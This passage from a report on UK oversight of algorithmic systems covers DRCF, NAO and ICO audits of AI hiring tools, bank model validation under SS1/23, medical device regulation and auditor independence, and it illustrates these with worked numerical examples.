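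A sound audit can still miss problems outside its scope. HireVue, an American video interview company, hired an auditing firm that reported finding no bias in its candidate assessments. According to press reports cited by the DRCF, the two companies had agreed to limit the audit to one use of the software, so the auditors did not examine the assessments that used facial analysis. By contrast, researchers at Northeastern University audited another hiring company, Pymetrics, and found that its algorithms were not free of bias but did carry out the fairness guarantees the company had claimed. This finding is narrower than "no bias" and more useful, because a reader can tell what the researchers checked.

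Audits also go out of date, sometimes quickly. The DRCF noted that some companies retrain their models weekly or daily. Some models retrain on each user's device, so different people have different versions. The DRCF suggested time limits on audit certificates but did not propose a period, and no single period would suit both a model that never changes and one that is retrained daily.

### What the four regulators thought they should do

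The DRCF based its paper partly on 14 interviews and two workshops with academics, companies, campaigners and officials. Some participants feared a "wild west" in which anyone could set up as an auditor. Others found the existing standards too vague to test a system against, or complained that companies cited trade secrets to keep auditors out. Several doubted that regulators could ever examine more than a fraction of the algorithms that might cause harm.

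From this the DRCF drew five possible jobs for regulators:

- **Timing:** stating when an audit should happen, whether before launch, at regular intervals or after specific concerns.
- **Standards:** turning legal requirements into criteria that an auditor can test, where this is possible.
- **Access:** helping auditors get the data, models and documents they need.
- **Consequences:** acting on what an audit finds, if necessary by stopping an organisation from using the system.
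- **False claims:** dealing with companies that mislead people about what their algorithms can do.

The hardest choice was whether to rely on outside auditors. A regulator that uses private firms to check compliance can cover many more systems, but it has less control over each check. The DRCF called this a weaker form of regulation and thought private audits might work better as an addition to regulators' own audits than as a replacement. That is probably right for high-stakes systems, but it assumes that the regulator would otherwise do the audit itself. Without private audits, most hiring tools would probably not be audited.

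The DRCF presented the paper as a basis for discussion, without committing anyone to action. It put forward six hypotheses about what "some regulators" might do and invited comments. Its *Response to call for input submissions* records 31 replies. In the DRCF's *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems* (2023), the regulators described how they were sharing technical knowledge and promised further work on the market for third-party audits.

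The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Equality Act, is not a member of the forum, so the four regulators could agree a common method for auditing hiring software without the body responsible for discrimination law. The DRCF acknowledged that an audit might show someone that a biased CV-screening algorithm had harmed them, but that the public lacked clear ways to challenge such decisions. Some people still have no redress, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), because many regulators have responsibility for some AI harms and no single body co-ordinates them.

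### The state auditors' white paper

The National Audit Office (NAO) also audits government departments, examining public spending on behalf of Parliament. In 2020 it worked with the state audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway on a white paper about auditing machine learning. According to *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement by Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, the five offices drew on pilot audits of AI, research, and their long experience of auditing ordinary software projects.

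The NAO's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* summarises the main risks the group identified. Developers tend to optimise a numerical score and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. The officials who will use the model may not tell the developers what they need, so the model adds to routine work instead of reducing it. Public bodies that rely on outside suppliers may take on a model they don't know how to maintain.

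None of these three risks is very unusual, and two could cause any IT project to fail. Jan Roar Beckstrom, chief data scientist at the Norwegian office's innovation lab, similarly wrote in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that auditors do not necessarily need specialised knowledge of AI, because much of the work resembles any audit of project management. They can ask whether the agency had a clear goal and who will maintain the model after the consultants leave.

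The NAO expected more of its auditors, who needed to understand the principles of machine learning, common programming languages and cloud services, and to be able to use suitable software. Each view seems right for a different part of the job. Anyone can ask what a model is for, but it takes some training to notice that a team tested its model on the same data used to build it. Beckstrom warned that this usually inflates the results. An auditor with the right skills could also rebuild the model from its documentation, or train a simpler one for comparison, and see whether the agency had good reason to choose a model that is hard to explain.

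The white paper came with a catalogue of audit questions and a tool for turning them into questionnaires. The NAO's *AI auditing tool*, which the five offices produced with Brazil's audit office, is a newer catalogue covering governance, data, model development, evaluation before launch, control of changes, and monitoring in live use. It gives public bodies checklists for each stage, so they can gather evidence while they build a system and be prepared for an audit.

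The NAO found few machine learning models making decisions in government when it first wrote about the subject. It now expects many more. In its AI strategy, the NAO (2026) set a goal of routinely auditing public services that use AI. It would not examine a private employer's use of the CV tool, but it could examine the tool if a government department used it to recruit civil servants.

### The ICO's framework and the powers behind it

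The ICO has gone further than the other British regulators in making audit a regular way of overseeing AI. It named AI a priority in its technology strategy for 2018 to 2021 and hired the computer scientist Reuben Binns as a research fellow to help design an auditing framework. In March 2019 Binns and his colleague Valeria Gallo published an outline of the framework for comment.

The outline had two parts. The first covered governance and accountability, including who in the organisation answers for its AI, how much risk they accept, and what records they keep. The second listed eight areas of risk:

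1. fairness and transparency in profiling
2. accuracy
3. fully automated decisions
4. security
5. trade-offs, for example between privacy and accuracy
6. collecting no more data than necessary, and using it only for the stated purpose
7. people's ability to exercise their data protection rights
8. effects on wider public interests and rights

The ICO consulted on draft guidance in February 2020 and published the final version that July. By 2022, according to the DRCF, the framework consisted of tools for the ICO's own staff, detailed guidance for organisations, and a toolkit organisations can use to assess their own risks throughout a system's life. An employer can therefore find out in advance much of what an ICO auditor is likely to ask. This makes it easier to prepare good evidence, but also easier to produce paperwork that looks better than the practice it describes.

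Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the ICO can audit any organisation that agrees to it. If an organisation refuses, the ICO can issue an assessment notice requiring it to let ICO staff check its compliance. The notice can require access to premises, documents and equipment, and to staff for interview. The organisation can appeal to a tribunal, but if it ignores the notice, the ICO can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

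The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the ICO a new power to issue an assessment notice requiring an organisation to commission and pay for a report from a person the ICO has approved. The FCA has long had a similar power over financial firms. The new power could matter a good deal for AI, since the ICO could demand a full technical audit of a model without having the specialists to do one itself. The organisation would still be paying its own examiner, though the ICO's approval should limit the temptation to choose a lenient one.

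### The audits of recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that develop or sell AI recruitment tools, with their consent rather than under its compulsory powers. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) gives the results but not how many companies were audited or how the ICO chose them. Some of the tools searched databases for likely candidates, some scored CVs and written applications, and others assessed people through games or interviews. The ICO excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data, such as software that reads emotions in video interviews.

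Auditors covered the same ten areas at each company: privacy management, data minimisation, contracts with third parties, security, transparency, impact assessments, trade-offs, training and test data, accuracy and bias, and human review. They read policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed privacy and technical staff. The ICO does not mention running applications through the tools itself. In the DRCF's terms, these were mainly governance audits. The ICO's information about bias came largely from the companies' own tests.

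The audits still found that some tools had a search function that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. One company had built a large database from job networking sites and data vendors, and used people's names and profiles to guess their gender and ethnicity. It used these guesses to let recruiters filter demographic groups in or out of the list of suggested candidates, not to check for bias. The ICO thought this was unlikely to be fair or to have an appropriate lawful basis. The company had hired an outside organisation to test the tool for adverse impact, but only on artificial data.

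Several other companies guessed candidates' characteristics to monitor bias, often from a name alone and frequently without the candidates' knowledge. Under data protection law, ethnicity is "special category data", which needs extra legal justification, and the ICO said that this applies to deliberate guesses too. The companies could not estimate most characteristics, and could sort ethnicity only into broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian".

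Guessing applicants' characteristics also tends to hide bias. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and a tool selects 30% of the men and 23% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold that many of the audited companies used. If the company guesses gender from names and misclassifies a random 10% of each group, it would measure selection rates of 29.3% for men and 23.7% for women. The ratio would then be 0.81, and the tool would pass.

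Other failings were less dramatic:

- One company had no planned accuracy test before launch and relied on its tool being "at least better than random". The ICO noted that it gave only indicative grades, which recruiters could change, but said that this standard would usually be too low for a tool that made decisions alone.
- The company with the large database told people that it kept their profiles for a year. It restarted the clock whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of them indefinitely.
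- One company's privacy policy sent candidates to the recruiters' policies for details, and the recruiters' policies sent them back.
- A company that made assessment games had not reviewed its impact assessments since 2019, despite several significant changes to the tool.

Many of the problems came from confusion over who was responsible. Data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which only follows a controller's instructions. Several vendors wrongly called themselves processors, and some tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the employers. The ICO pointed out that an employer cannot control what a vendor did with people's data before the employer became its customer. Two years later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained more broadly that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability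 to the organisations that use their systems.

The ICO also found good practice. Some companies trained a separate model for each employer using only that employer's applicants, which avoided pooling data across employers. Others asked candidates for their demographic details in an optional survey after the assessment. This is lawful if the company handles consent properly, and much more accurate than guessing the details, although people who answer may differ from those who decline.

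### What consenting, unnamed companies can show

The auditors made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies fully accepted 97% of the recommendations and partly accepted the other 3% (about nine), although the ICO wrote in its summary that all had been accepted. The companies rated the audits at least nine out of ten for improving their understanding of the law and helping them reduce risks.

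These figures show that the companies co-operated, but not how much the tools improved. The ICO followed up only with companies that had significant outstanding risks or areas of non-compliance. It confirmed that those companies had worked towards making the changes, but did not confirm that they had finished.

Consent helps auditors find problems, because a company that expects advice may show them things it would hide from an investigator. A vendor that expected a fine would be very unlikely to volunteer its ethnicity filter. The audits are therefore good evidence that these practices existed in the British market, and they gave the ICO specific examples on which to base its advice.

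The ICO's audit findings are poor evidence of how common the practices were. Companies with something to hide could refuse to take part, which would make the sample look better than the market. If the ICO had approached companies it was already worried about, the sample might look worse. Readers cannot tell which effect was larger without knowing how many companies took part or how the ICO found them. "Several AI providers" could mean three companies out of six or three out of thirty.

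Anonymity further limits the audits' usefulness. The employer considering the CV tool cannot find out whether the ICO audited it or whether its vendor was the one with the filter. The ICO's case studies use "Organisation A" for at least three different kinds of company, so readers cannot add up one company's failings. Each audited company did receive its own report, and the employer could ask the vendor whether it has one and refuse to buy without seeing it. However, a vendor that had never been audited could truthfully say it had nothing to show.

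### Nominal human review

The 2024 audits also did not check whether recruiters used the tools as intended, because that depended on the employers, whom the ICO had not audited. The companies told the ICO that they had designed the tools to support human recruiters, not to decide alone, and the auditors assessed them on that basis.

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers talked to the ICO voluntarily about how they automated recruitment. The ICO published its findings in *Recruitment rewired* on 31 March 2026 and stated that the exercise was neither an audit nor an investigation. Its main conclusion is that many employers that automate recruitment are "likely" relying on decisions made solely by software.

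Most of these employers thought that their tools only supported decisions, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The ICO gives an example in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report. A tool scores each candidate red, amber or green, and a manager is told to review all the scores. The manager concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The manager has made a decision about the green candidates, but the ICO regards the red candidates' rejections as solely automated.

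The CV tool in the running example is a clearer case. The employer's recruiters read only the highest-scoring CVs, so the software alone has rejected everyone else. The employer could truthfully tell an auditor that a person approves every shortlist, but that approval doesn't help applicants the software has already rejected.

Lawyers have offered short versions of the test. Kingsley Napley (2026) counts a decision as automated if the human cannot genuinely influence the outcome. *Algorithms in the hiring room* (James and Capper, 2026) bases the test on whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome beforehand. The manager in the ICO's example apparently had the authority but didn't use it, so an auditor who read only job descriptions and training materials would miss the problem. Records of how long managers spent on each application, and how often they overturned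 a red score, would be better evidence. But a manager who never overturns a score may be rubber-stamping, or may have read every application and agreed with a good tool. An auditor could tell the difference by including some deliberately wrong scores and checking whether the manager overturns them.

### The new rules, the code and the guidance

The ICO's *Introduction* to the recruitment report explains that a decision counts as automated decision-making (ADM) under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, if it is made without meaningful human involvement and has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A job rejection can have such an effect.

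Until 5 February 2026, the law prohibited automated decision-making, with narrow exceptions. Under the 2025 Act, organisations may now use it if they provide certain safeguards and a right to challenge it, as Kingsley Napley explains. Tighter limits still apply where special category data is involved, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. A tool that automatically rejected people based on a guess at their ethnicity would probably fall under those limits, besides breaking equality law.

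The change makes the ICO's finding less serious than it would have been under the old rules, when many of these employers might have been making decisions illegally. They can now keep the automation, but they must tell applicants about it and let them contest the result and ask for a person to review it. Employers that wrongly believe a human is deciding have little reason to offer these safeguards, and the ICO concluded that employers' existing safeguards fell short of what the law would require.

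According to Mondaq, the ICO also expects employers to monitor for bias, including through monthly reviews. This is reasonable for a large employer, but a small one with few applicants each month would do better to pool several months of data or rely on the vendor's results from many customers.

The ICO published draft guidance on automated decision-making together with the recruitment report, and took comments until 29 May 2026. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

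Regulations made in 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Courts and the ICO must take a statutory code into account where it is relevant, so this one would give auditors firmer criteria than ordinary guidance does, although breaking it is not in itself an offence. The code still seems to be unpublished. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) includes an article on what to expect from it.

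Meanwhile, the ICO has continued to rely largely on persuasion. In October, Poireault (2026) reported in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that ten leading AI companies had committed to improvements after the ICO called for evidence. Someone will still have to check whether they keep those commitments. The same month, Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, described another call for evidence, this time on AI agents, which carry out tasks for people with some independence. The responses will feed into the code. One of the call's six themes is who counts as the controller when an agent handles personal data, which several recruitment companies had already got wrong with much simpler software.

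## Model validation in finance, medicine and essential services

The ICO can audit a CV-screening tool, but nobody has to show that the tool works before an employer starts using it. Banks and makers of medical devices face stricter rules. The UK's Medical Devices Regulations date from 2002, and since about 2007 banks have had to validate their own models if they want to use them to calculate how much capital they must hold. Both sets of rules are much older than the government's general policy on AI.

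Validation means having people who did not build a model produce evidence that it is fit for a stated use. Besides testing performance, they check whether the test data resemble the people the organisation will use the model on, whether the theory behind the model makes sense, and whether staff will use the results as the developers intended. The conclusion covers only the stated use, so a bank that validates a model for personal loans would need to validate it again for mortgages.

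### One credit model under SS1/23

The fullest British account of how to validate models is *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 and covers AI and every other kind of statistical model, including models that banks buy. It sets out what supervisors expect and is not a law, but a bank that ignores those expectations can face serious consequences.

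It applies only to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to use their own models for capital calculations. *PS6/23* (2023) explains that its publisher, the Prudential Regulation Authority, settled on this scope after a consultation. Insurers, credit unions and the British branches of foreign banks are excluded.

Suppose one of these banks builds a model to estimate the chance that a personal loan applicant will default within a year. The bank first enters it in an inventory of all its models. The entry records the model's intended and actual uses, its known weaknesses, the range of data behind it, who is responsible for validating it, and what they found. If the developers used loans to people earning between £15,000 and £90,000, the entry would show that an estimate for someone earning £200,000 deserves less confidence.

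The bank then puts the model in a tier based on its materiality and complexity. Materiality depends on how much money and how many customers are involved, and on how important the model is to the bank's decisions. Complexity depends on the data and method and, where necessary, on how hard the model is to explain and whether it could be biased. The loan model would go in the top tier, so validators would examine it more thoroughly and more often than a model that forecasts calls to the bank's helpline.

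The PRA's job is to keep banks safe, and it tells them to judge a model's materiality partly by its possible effect on their solvency and financial performance. A model that treated a few hundred customers very unfairly could therefore end up in a low tier, and so could the CV tool. If the bank used the tool to recruit staff, it would arguably count as a model, because the PRA's definition covers qualitative data and general business decisions. It would probably get a fairly light review, since bad recruitment software is unlikely to threaten a bank's solvency. But it would at least have an entry in the inventory, a named owner and a check by someone who didn't build it, which is more than the law requires of a supermarket using the same software.

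Next, the validators examine the loan model. The PRA expects them to have had no part in developing it, to have no stake in whether the bank approves it, and to report to different managers from the developers. They review the theory, data and calculations, and run further tests where the developers haven't provided enough evidence. The developers' documentation has to be good enough for an outside expert to reproduce the results. The validators then make recommendations to whoever approves models, who must make sure the developers fix any problems.

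This is first-party assurance, since the bank employs everyone involved. The bank's internal auditors check the validators' work, and one senior manager is personally accountable for the whole system. The bank assesses itself against the principles every year, but the PRA sees the results only if it asks for them.

Validation continues after approval. Imagine that the bank makes 10,000 loans and compares the model's forecasts with what happened a year later.

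| Risk band | Loans | Forecast defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 60 (1%) | 78 (1.3%) |
| Medium | 3,000 | 120 (4%) | 156 (5.2%) |
| High | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 156 (15.6%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 (3%) | 390 (3.9%) |

If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would typically move the total by only about 17, so it would not explain 90 extra defaults. However, a rise in unemployment can push many borrowers into default at once. The bank also needs to know if the model is accurate only while unemployment stays low.

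The model still ranks borrowers well. People in the high-risk band defaulted 12 times as often as people in the low-risk band, exactly as forecast, but all the forecasts were too low by the same proportion. The bank could multiply them by 1.3 while its developers look for the cause. The PRA calls this a post-model adjustment and expects someone independent to review it. If a bank keeps making adjustments for the same weakness, the PRA expects it to consider whether the model's design is flawed. If all three bands had defaulted at the same rate, no multiplier would have helped, and the bank would have had to restrict the model or replace it.

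These figures cover only people who got loans, so, like hiring data, they don't show how rejected applicants would have done. Some lenders address this by lending to a small random sample of people below the cut-off and accepting the losses. An employer could do something similar by interviewing a few applicants with low scores.

### What financial firms know about the models they buy

Financial firms increasingly buy their most important AI systems rather than build them. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the fourth AI survey by the Bank and the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full version.

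| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that came from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Systems rated highly material that came from third parties | 35% | 53% |

The regulators warned against comparing the years too directly, because different firms answered and the survey's scope changed. Firms also decided for themselves which systems were highly material. Even so, the rise in outside suppliers' share of these systems, from 35% to 53% in two years, is large.

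Firms' understanding of the AI they buy is harder to gauge. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, largely because of third-party models. In 2026, DIGIT reported, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a constraint on using outside systems. Some of the other 66% may also have been unable to see inside those systems, but were satisfied with the vendor's assurances or had not looked. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), the FCA talked to about 140 firms during 2025 and concluded that they found it a "challenge" to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fitted their own approach to risk.

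The survey also suggests that firms are better at writing policies than at checking their systems. Of those that completed the full version, 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. A good number of financial firms would therefore be slow to notice a problem like the 90 extra defaults. Many of the firms surveyed are outside the scope of SS1/23, so the figures don't show that banks are ignoring the PRA.

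### Validating a model that nobody at the bank can see

When a bank buys a loan model from a vendor that keeps the code and training data secret, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects the bank to satisfy itself that the model has been validated as strictly as the bank's own models. The PRA also expects the bank to check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and to validate its own use of the model by monitoring results among its customers.

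The bank's validators can do some of this validation well without seeing the model. They can change one input at a time and look for absurd results, such as a score that gets worse when an applicant's income rises. They can submit the same application twice to see whether the score stays the same. They can also ask the vendor to score old applications with known outcomes, although this test will overstate the model's accuracy if the vendor trained it on credit records that include the same borrowers.

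The validators can't judge the reasoning behind the model, and the results may not make up for that. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American mortgage models performed well on data from years when house prices rose almost everywhere. Someone who read the assumptions could have asked what would happen if prices fell nationwide, but nobody could have learned that from the good results of those years. Results also arrive late. If a model predicts whether a borrower will default within a year, the bank has to wait a year to check the prediction, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

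A bank in this position can validate its use of the model but has to take the model partly on trust. This may be acceptable if the vendor keeps the version fixed and gives notice of changes, and if the bank limits the model to small loans until it has its own results. If the vendor can change the model without telling anyone, the bank is in effect monitoring the model rather than validating it.

Generative AI is harder to validate because it can give different answers to the same question and often works as one component among several. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June discussion among members from banks, technology companies and universities. Members noted that firms often classify generative AI as high risk under SS1/23, which makes it difficult to apply lighter controls to less risky uses. They suggested testing the whole system as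 well as its parts, allowing for safeguards when deciding how risky a system is, and relying more on validation by outcomes. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) describes similar complaints at meetings in late 2025 that traditional validation was slowing the adoption of AI.

Firms that want to use AI have an interest in lighter checks, and a validator who never slows anything down is probably not doing much. But the firms are right that if nearly every generative tool goes in the top tier, validators can no longer use the tiers to decide where to spend their time. A tool that drafts internal emails should not get the same scrutiny as one that summarises an applicant's finances for a loan decision. The case for relying on outcomes is weaker, because doing so works for common errors that show up quickly but much less well for rare conditions such as a recession.

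Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish guidance by the end of 2026 on the level of assurance expected from senior managers, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties", which would let financial regulators supervise them directly. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach.

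Direct supervision would help detect a flawed model that many lenders use. Each lender may see a slightly disappointing year, and only someone comparing lenders' results would spot the pattern. Members of the Bank's consortium made a similar point about errors that spread slowly between firms. But the rules for critical third parties are mainly about keeping services running, and a credit model can give wrong results while running normally.

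### Medical devices and the AI Airlock

In medicine, the manufacturer has to produce the validation evidence. Software counts as a medical device in the UK if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. A program that marks possible tumours on chest scans would qualify, but one that only stores the scans normally would not. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates these devices.

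The law classifies devices by risk. For most devices in the lowest class, the manufacturer can itself declare that the product complies. For a higher class, it has to pay an approved body, an independent organisation designated by the MHRA, to examine its evidence and processes. The manufacturer of the tumour software would submit clinical evidence that the software works on the intended patients. After a product goes on sale, the manufacturer has to keep monitoring it and report serious incidents to the MHRA.

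Unlike in the banks' system, the people who built the product also produce most of the evidence, and outsiders review it. Even a good review can miss a local problem. Software trained on images from one make of scanner may perform worse at a hospital that uses another make, and someone at the hospital has to check for this.

The rules also work better for products that stay the same after approval, such as hip implants, than for software that its maker keeps retraining. In 2024 the MHRA opened the AI Airlock, a sandbox in which developers and regulators work through such problems using real products. The pilot included software that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports, a model that predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are at risk, and a system that monitors other AI tools for declining performance after hospitals install them. A second phase followed with a new group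 of products.

The MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) calls both phases successful but gives no results from either. It announces a third phase, with three more years of funding, to focus on monitoring devices after hospitals start using them. This focus suggests that the first two phases left that problem largely unsolved.

The same announcement gives the government's response to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The commission concluded that regulators rely too much on one-time assessments and should assess AI devices throughout their working lives, with controls in proportion to the risk. On 6 October ministers accepted all 44 recommendations. Their commitments include:

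- **Changes to devices:** the MHRA will issue draft guidance by December 2026 on managing AI devices that change over time.
- **Classification:** in 2027 it will consult on which AI products count as medical devices and which class they belong in, the subject of the commission's first recommendation.
- **Earlier use:** the government will explore letting the NHS use promising tools sooner, under close supervision, while developers gather more evidence.
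- **Patients:** the government will work on telling patients when AI is part of their care and on better redress when care falls short.

A plan with dates and responsibilities for all 44 is due by spring 2027, so for now ministers have accepted the general direction more than any specific rules.

The proposal for earlier use is the most difficult. Some failures appear only in ordinary hospitals, with tired staff and old equipment, so a developer can't find them all in advance. But with earlier use, the first patients would be helping to test the product. Whether that is fair depends on whether they know about it, how closely doctors check the results, and whether anyone compensates a patient whose tumour the software missed. Close supervision also has to involve more than the quick glance that the ICO found recruiters giving red-rated candidates.

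### Energy, water and transport

Operators of essential services already use AI to forecast demand, run equipment more efficiently and detect faults. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) summarises a November paper on the subject from techUK, a trade association for technology companies. The association favours more assurance and little new regulation, as one would expect given that its members sell AI systems and assurance services. It argues that existing sector regulators should handle AI in these industries, and that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the wrong place for AI rules.

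According to techUK, most of these operators buy AI instead of building it, which makes the purchase a good time to demand evidence. A water company buying software to control its pumps could refuse to sign until the supplier had shown how the software behaves when a sensor fails. techUK also wants suppliers to be able to reuse evidence with many customers, to save everyone money. This makes sense for evidence about the software itself, but tests on one company's pipes may be a poor guide to how it will perform on another's. For the same reason, the PRA expects banks to validate their own use of a vendor's model as well.

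techUK also asks the government to map where essential services use AI and who is responsible for it. This request deserves some weight, because such a map would expose the industry to more scrutiny. It also shows how far these sectors are behind the banks, whose supervisor expects each of them to keep an inventory of every model. Other requests are for criteria on when AI-supported decisions need extra safeguards, shared expectations from regulators, and the inclusion of AI in existing systems for reporting incidents.

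### Who pays, who checks and what follows failure

| Sector | Who pays | Who checks | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks under SS1/23 | The bank | The bank's own validators and internal auditors, under PRA supervision | The bank adjusts, restricts or replaces the model, and the PRA can intervene |
| Medical devices | The manufacturer | The manufacturer alone for most low-risk devices, and an approved body for others | The manufacturer reports serious incidents and corrects or recalls the device, and the MHRA can take it off the market |
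| Essential services | The supplier or the operator, depending on the contract | Usually whoever the operator chooses | The operator reports serious disruption to its regulator, under rules that mostly predate AI |

In all three sectors, the organisation that wants to use or sell a system also pays the people who check it. This matters least when a bad model would harm that organisation. A bank that underestimates defaults loses its own money, so it has good reason to listen to its validators. It has much less reason to worry about a model that rejects people who would have repaid, because that loss never appears in its accounts.

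When medical software misses a tumour, the patient suffers and the manufacturer may not hear about it for years, if ever. This is a strong argument for having an approved body examine such software before hospitals use it, and for the MHRA to be careful about what it leaves in the lowest risk class. Households are also in a weak position if their water company relies on poor software, because they can't switch supplier and depend on the regulator to ask how the company checked it.

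## Independence and access: when an outside check deserves belief

Banks, makers of medical devices and water companies all pay the people who check their AI, and so does a vendor that hires an auditor for its CV tool. Yet most people would trust an outside check over the developer's own. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Developers have reason to overstate how good their systems are.
2. An outsider does not have that reason.
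3. The outsider can see enough of the system to judge it.
4. A bad finding has consequences.

A pass from a careful auditor is stronger evidence than a pass from one who is anxious to please clients. Suppose 50 of the 100 CV tools on the market treat men and women acceptably. A careful auditor passes 45 of these good tools and mistakenly passes five of the bad ones, so a tool with a pass has a 90% chance of being good. An auditor who is anxious to please clients passes the same 45 good tools and 30 bad ones, so a tool with a pass has a 60% chance of being good, little better than the 50% a buyer could have assumed without any audit.

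Vendors can also misuse careful, honest auditors. If every vendor hires three of them and publishes only the best result, and the auditors make mistakes independently, nearly all the good tools will have a pass, but so will about 14 of the bad ones. The chance that a tool with a pass is good then falls to 79%.

### Auditors and the clients who pay them

Some of the best evidence on these premises comes from *Code & conduct* (2024), a study of New York City's bias-audit law by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the American research group Data & Society. Since July 2023 the law has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of any automated tool that substantially assists their hiring, and to publish the results. The researchers interviewed fewer than 20 people, most of them from firms that sold the audits, so the study is better evidence of how auditors work than of what happened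 to job applicants.

The interviews support the suspicion that companies will not volunteer bad news. Someone who had worked for a vendor said everybody was scared to publish an impact ratio below 0.8 because it would invite a lawsuit. Other companies told auditors they couldn't be biased because they didn't record applicants' sex or ethnicity. They were wrong but may well have believed it, and an outsider can help catch such honest mistakes too.

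Auditors may not be free of the same pressures. The New York law bars them from having a financial stake in the product or in the employer's results, but they still collect a fee and probably hope for more work next year. The Ada Lovelace Institute found firms selling four services: preparing employers for an audit, carrying it out, advising on how to improve the results, and certifying that an audit had been done properly. Some firms sold audits and advice together. One firm did not audit clients it had prepared, because it took independence to mean that nothing an auditor does should count as advice, but other firms interpreted independence differently.

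The term "third-party" can hide who is paying. The UK government counts an independent firm as a third party even if the vendor hired it. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls an audit second-party when a company commissions it from a separate organisation. That definition would probably cover most of what British assurance firms sell.

Auditors sometimes criticise the companies that pay them. Meta commissioned a civil rights audit of its platform in 2020, and the auditors reported failures on issues from voter suppression to hate speech. Auditors also have reputations to protect, since readers have little reason to trust a firm that passes everyone. But this restrains auditors only if clients want reports that other people will believe. An employer that only needs a document to satisfy a city law may prefer a lenient firm.

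Pollution control offers a better test of whether payment matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI vendors could pay into a similar fund and let a regulator choose the auditor, though a judgement about fairness is harder to recheck than a chimney reading. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends milder measures, including separate roles for preparing, auditing and certifying, limits on how close auditors can get to clients, and a public register of certified auditors.

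### What an auditor can find at each level of access

Even an independent auditor needs access to the system. The New York audits were technically simple, but many employers did not know their applicants' sex or ethnicity. Some auditors guessed these from names, which the law prohibits. One employer assumed an even split between men and women. If it applied that assumption to both the applicants and the people selected, its impact ratio would be 1.0 whatever the tool did. Vendors often held the missing data, and one auditor recalled having to be aggressive to get it.

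The problem extends beyond New York. Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people involved in algorithmic auditing. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, auditors from outside a company had trouble getting full access to its systems, while its own staff did not. The UK government suggests that clients hold back because they want to protect commercial secrets, put delivery first, or don't realise what risks their systems pose. Some also fear that sharing too much would weaken their security. The government wants a new consortium to map what assessors need.

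Access comes in roughly four levels.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could find in the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Policies, design papers and the vendor's own test results | The vendor trained the model on past hires and never tested it on people with career breaks |
| Black-box queries | The ability to submit CVs and read the scores | Two CVs that differ only in a gap for childcare get different scores |
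| Black-box queries with records | Real applicants' CVs, groups and results as well | The tool selects 60% of qualified men and 45% of qualified women |
| White-box inspection | The code, training data and inner workings of the model as well | The model gives weight to postcodes, or treats part-time work as a sign of low ability |

An auditor who sees only documents can find gaps in the vendor's work but has to believe what the vendor wrote. Black-box queries let the auditor check some of it. They work well for testing a particular suspicion but are poor at finding a problem nobody suspects. If a CV has 20 features that could each be present or absent, the auditor can vary them one at a time in 20 tests, but there are 190 pairs, 1,140 sets of three and more than a million combinations in all. The auditor could easily miss that a tool marks people down only when they have a career gap, a part-time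 job and a foreign degree.

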